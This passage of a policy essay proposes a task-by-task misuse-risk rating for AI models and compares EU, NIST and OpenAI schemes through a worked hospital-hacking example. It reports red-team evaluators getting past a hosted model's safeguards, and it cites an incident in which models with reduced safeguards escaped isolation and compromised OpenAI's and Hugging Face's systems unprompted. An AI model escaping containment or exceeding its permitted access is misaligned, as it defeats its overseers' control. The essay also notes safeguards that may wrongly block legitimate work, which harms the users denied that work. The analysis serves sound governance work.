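Whether a restriction does more harm than good depends on how many attackers switch to an alternative and how good that alternative is. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a hosted model and the provider stops 60 percent of them, so 400 succeed. The government then closes the model to all of them, and 300 give up while 700 switch to an open-weight model. If the open model is good enough for 70 percent of their attacks, 490 succeed, and the restriction has made things worse. If it is good enough for only 40 percent, 280 succeed, and the restriction has helped. In this example, the break-even point is about 57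 percent.

Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, but the Kimi K3 results suggest that they vary by task. An attacker who wants to break into a small, badly defended network can already switch to an open-weight model with some hope of success. An attacker who needed working attacks on an up-to-date browser had no such alternative in July 2026, so the argument about displaced users is much weaker for that task.

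## What would a rating built on these tests look like?

Governments and AI companies already judge how much harm a model could do in the wrong hands. Their schemes cover many of the questions that export officials ask. They differ mainly over what to do when attackers could use another model instead.

### Three existing schemes

In July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signing is voluntary, but CSET suggests that its safety chapter may influence what other governments expect. That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Companies that sign accept that they will often need state-of-the-art tests, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out a risk.

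The American scheme, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It is also voluntary. It sets out seven objectives for developers, from anticipating misuse to disclosing how they manage it, but does not grade models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two grades, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the rewrite was under way in August 2026, but the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), from November, still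 uses both grades.

| Question | *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | NIST | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do evaluators test the model without safeguards? | Yes, outside evaluators can use the version with the fewest safeguards | Recommended, alongside tests with safeguards | Yes, on a version that almost never refuses |
| Do they consider later fine-tuning? | Yes, they try to match what a realistic attacker could do | Yes, as one way to get the best performance | Yes, if the company will release the weights |
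| Does open release change the assessment? | Yes, developers consider how they will distribute the model | Yes, because developers can hardly undo it | Yes, it can require a new assessment |
| Does availability elsewhere count? | A model weaker than one that anyone can download is exempt from the security duties | Yes, only the added risk counts | Tools from 2021 count towards the biology grade, and rivals' models can affect the safeguards required |

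The three schemes are closest on testing. In each, evaluators look for the most an attacker could get out of a model. NIST usefully adds that they should consider every kind of access an attacker might have, from a restricted API to the weights, and find the least access that still allows the harm.

There is less agreement on availability. Under NIST's approach, a model's risk falls whenever a rival releases something similar. OpenAI compares the help its models give beginners in biology with the tools available in 2021, so a model can't lose its High grade because competitors have caught up. OpenAI may, however, relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's approach is better in principle because the grade still reflects the increased danger, even if one company can no longer do much about it.

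A capability grade doesn't settle whether a company should release a model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking skills in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical grade, the first it had given. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

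The 2025 framework had called for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, had pointed out that the framework did not yet specify them. So the release depended on protections that OpenAI worked out later. An open-weight model with the same grade couldn't rely on filters or monitoring.

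### Five entries for each task

The export control tests suggest a way to keep these matters apart. The scheme below is only an illustration, and no government or company uses it. For each harmful task, evaluators would fill in five entries:

- Capability is how well the model performs the task once evaluators have removed its safeguards. They ignore the developer's restrictions, as missile officials do when they calculate a rocket's range.
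- Adaptation cost is the figure for an attacker who already has the weights, so it doesn't depend on how the developer plans to release the model.
- Availability is how well the same attacker could do with the best model that a control can't reach.
- Visibility is what the provider can learn about who is using the model and why.
- Withdrawal is whether the provider can refuse a request or cut off a user, and how quickly.

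A single total would be misleading. Suppose evaluators scored each entry from 0 to 10 for danger. An open-weight spelling checker might get 0 for capability, adaptation cost and availability, but 10 each for visibility and withdrawal, because its developer can't see its users or stop them. A well-guarded hosted model that can attack power stations might get 10 for capability, 5 each for adaptation cost and availability, and 0 for the other two. Both would total 20, though the spelling checker is harmless.

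The entries can't be summed, because some of them matter only in combination with others. It doesn't matter that nobody can withdraw a spelling checker, because it can't do the harmful task. Excellent records of a provider's own customers don't reduce the risk from a copy on somebody else's computer.

Evaluators should therefore take the entries in order. They start by comparing the model's capability with the level an attacker needs. If the model falls short, they ask whether the attacker has the resources to close the gap. If not, the model needs no restriction for that task, and the evaluators can stop.

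If the model is good enough, or an attacker could afford to make it so, the evaluators next assess availability, because a restriction denies attackers very little if they can do equally well with a model no one controls. If they can't, visibility and withdrawal determine which restriction could work. A provider can offer the model under conditions if it can detect misuse and cut it off, but a developer that can do neither can only withhold the model.

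### Two models with the same ability

All the numbers in this example are invented. Evaluators want to know whether a model can take over a hospital's computer network, starting from one stolen password. They assume the attacker is a criminal group with two experienced programmers, $50,000 and three months. Specialists have decided that such a group becomes a serious threat if it succeeds in 40 percent of its attempts.

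The evaluators test two models on a simulated hospital. One developer plans to publish its model's weights, and the other will keep its model on its own servers.

| Entry | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Succeeds in 30% of attempts | Succeeds in 30% of attempts |
| Adaptation cost | At most $20,000 to reach 50% | At most $20,000 to reach 50% |
| Availability | Best free alternative reaches 15% | Best free alternative reaches 15% |
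| Visibility | None | All requests, and the identity of customers who do security work |
| Withdrawal | None | Can refuse requests, and closes an attacker's account after a week on average |

Neither model reaches 40 percent as it stands, but the criminals could easily afford the $20,000 and have no comparable alternative. A rating based only on capability, adaptation cost and availability would therefore be the same for both models.

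Visibility and withdrawal don't apply to the open-weight model, because the developer will never see the users or be able to stop them. The evaluators have to decide from what they know before release, and in this case they should advise against publishing the weights for now. The developer could offer the model through an API in the meantime.

The hosted model can go ahead under conditions. To test those conditions, the evaluators pose as criminals and use the service. They get past some of its safeguards and succeed in 25 percent of their attempts before the provider closes their account.

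Suppose 40 criminal groups each attack two hospitals a week, for a total of 4,160 attempts a year. Suppose also that they succeed at the same rates as in the simulation.

- With only the free alternative, they succeed 624 times.
- If the first developer publishes its weights and every group adapts them, they succeed 2,080 times.
- If the second developer offers its hosted model instead, and each group manages to use it for five weeks of the year and the free alternative for the other 47, they succeed 664 times.

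Publishing the weights would therefore add 1,456 break-ins a year, while hosting an equally capable model would add 40. The exact figures don't matter. The gap comes entirely from the host's ability to see how the model is used and to withdraw access.

If someone discovers a month later that $2,000 is enough to adapt either model, the hosted model's provider can still tighten its filters, while the other developer can only warn the hospitals.

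Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A cheaper competitor might skip such monitoring, so evaluators should test what each provider detects instead of giving every hosted model the same credit for it.

### When thieves take the weights

If someone steals the hosted model's weights, the model's capability and adaptation cost stay the same, because the evaluators had already assumed that the attacker had the weights. But the provider can't monitor or withdraw the stolen copy.

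If one criminal group steals the weights and keeps them to itself, its 104 attempts a year produce 52 break-ins, compared with about 16 using the free alternative. If the group posts the weights online, the total for all 40 groups rises to 2,080, the same as if the developer had published them. Shutting down the original service then would mostly hurt its lawful customers, because the attackers would no longer need it.

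A hosted model's rating is therefore only as good as the provider's security. NIST advises developers not to build a model whose safety depends on secrecy until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. For models that could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that all developers protect against even well-funded attackers, including those who try to steal or modify the weights. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations if its competitors don't.

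The entry for withdrawal should state who could plausibly steal the model, as in "yes, unless a foreign intelligence service takes the weights" rather than just "yes".

### When a rival catches up

Suppose instead that nobody steals a model, but a year later another company publishes one that also reaches 50 percent after $20,000 of work. The entry for availability rises from 15 to 50 percent. The 40 groups can now expect 2,080 successful break-ins a year whether or not the two original developers restrict their models.

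There is now little reason to hold back the first model's weights, at least for this task. Meanwhile, the danger to hospitals has more than tripled, so the government should focus on defending them. A rating that counted only added risk would show no concern for either original model, and people might conclude that the problem was over.

It is less clear whether the provider of the hosted model should relax its safeguards. OpenAI would allow itself to do so only if it had confirmed the rival's release and judged that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible because some attackers are too careless or unskilled to set up a downloaded model and would otherwise come back to the hosted one.

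Under the European code, a developer no longer has to meet the security commitments for a model once a more capable one is free to download. This makes sense if the free model is better at every dangerous task. But the developer's model can be weaker overall and still be better at hacking, so evaluators should compare the two models one task at a time.

### How well would this hold up?

The 40 percent threshold would soon be out of date. Hospitals would improve their defences, and criminals might decide that a lower success rate was still profitable. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own thresholds. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, redefined the threshold for automated AI research in April, and revised that definition again in July because it had "proven difficult to operationalize". In May it changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

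No scheme can completely avoid going out of date, but a rating can have an expiry date, as the temporary US control on satellite-image software did. Availability would need the most frequent updates, because one release can change it overnight. A new rating can't undo the release of an open-weight model, but hospitals can still learn from it that they are in more danger, and evaluators can use it to judge the next model.

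A more serious problem is that people keep finding abilities that the original tests missed. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety, with a larger margin for more severe harms or less certain evidence. The margin should also be larger for open-weight models, because their developers can't act on later discoveries. If criminals have $50,000, evaluators might spend $250,000 trying to adapt an open-weight model before concluding that it is out of the criminals' reach.

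Nobody knows whether five times the attacker's budget would be enough. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer in its testing but dropped the figure in October 2024, saying the science wasn't mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. The scheme can at least require evaluators to state their margin, so that others can argue about it.

Testing a model without safeguards can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal hacking evaluation in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, although nobody had told them to target it. Evaluators would need much better isolation before testing the most capable models this way, and an agency that required the tests would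 have to check that isolation.

Another objection is that success at one task is weak evidence about another, which NIST warns is true even when the tasks appear related. A model that can take over a simulated hospital might fail against a bank, and its hospital score can't be used to judge its ability in chemistry. Evaluators would have to fill in a separate profile for each combination of task and kind of attacker, so five tasks and three kinds of attacker would mean 15 profiles for every model.

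Evaluators can save some work by testing the hardest step first. If a model can't help with a step that is essential to an attack, and the attacker can't do that step alone, the model probably won't be much help with the whole attack. But the scheme doesn't cover harmful tasks that nobody has thought to list, and for a general-purpose model there will always be some.

The profile also leaves out the benefits to defenders. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window" in which defenders may have a temporary advantage. A developer can give vetted defenders access to a hosted model before anyone else, though safeguards can still hinder their work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse and could then interrupt long tasks, including ones unrelated to security.

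Some defenders need an open-weight model. A hospital, for example, might not be allowed to send details of its network to an outside company, so it would want to run the model on its own computers. Withholding the weights would leave that hospital worse off, and no entry in the profile reflects this. Anthropic requires its own risk reports to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. An agency that restricted a model should have to explain why reducing the risks justifies the lost benefits, including those lost to defenders.

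Finally, an agency may not have the expertise to fill in the entries. NIST notes that information about chemical and biological weapons is often closely guarded and that developers may lack specialists too. It suggests that governments, which know more about likely attackers, describe those attackers' skills and resources, and that developers, which know more about their models, test the models against those descriptions.

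That would help with capability and adaptation cost, but availability is harder to judge because someone has to keep testing other companies' models. An agency without an institute like those that tested Kimi K3 would have to rely on other governments or the developer for those tests. A developer that wants to publish its weights has an interest in finding that its rivals' models are just as dangerous.
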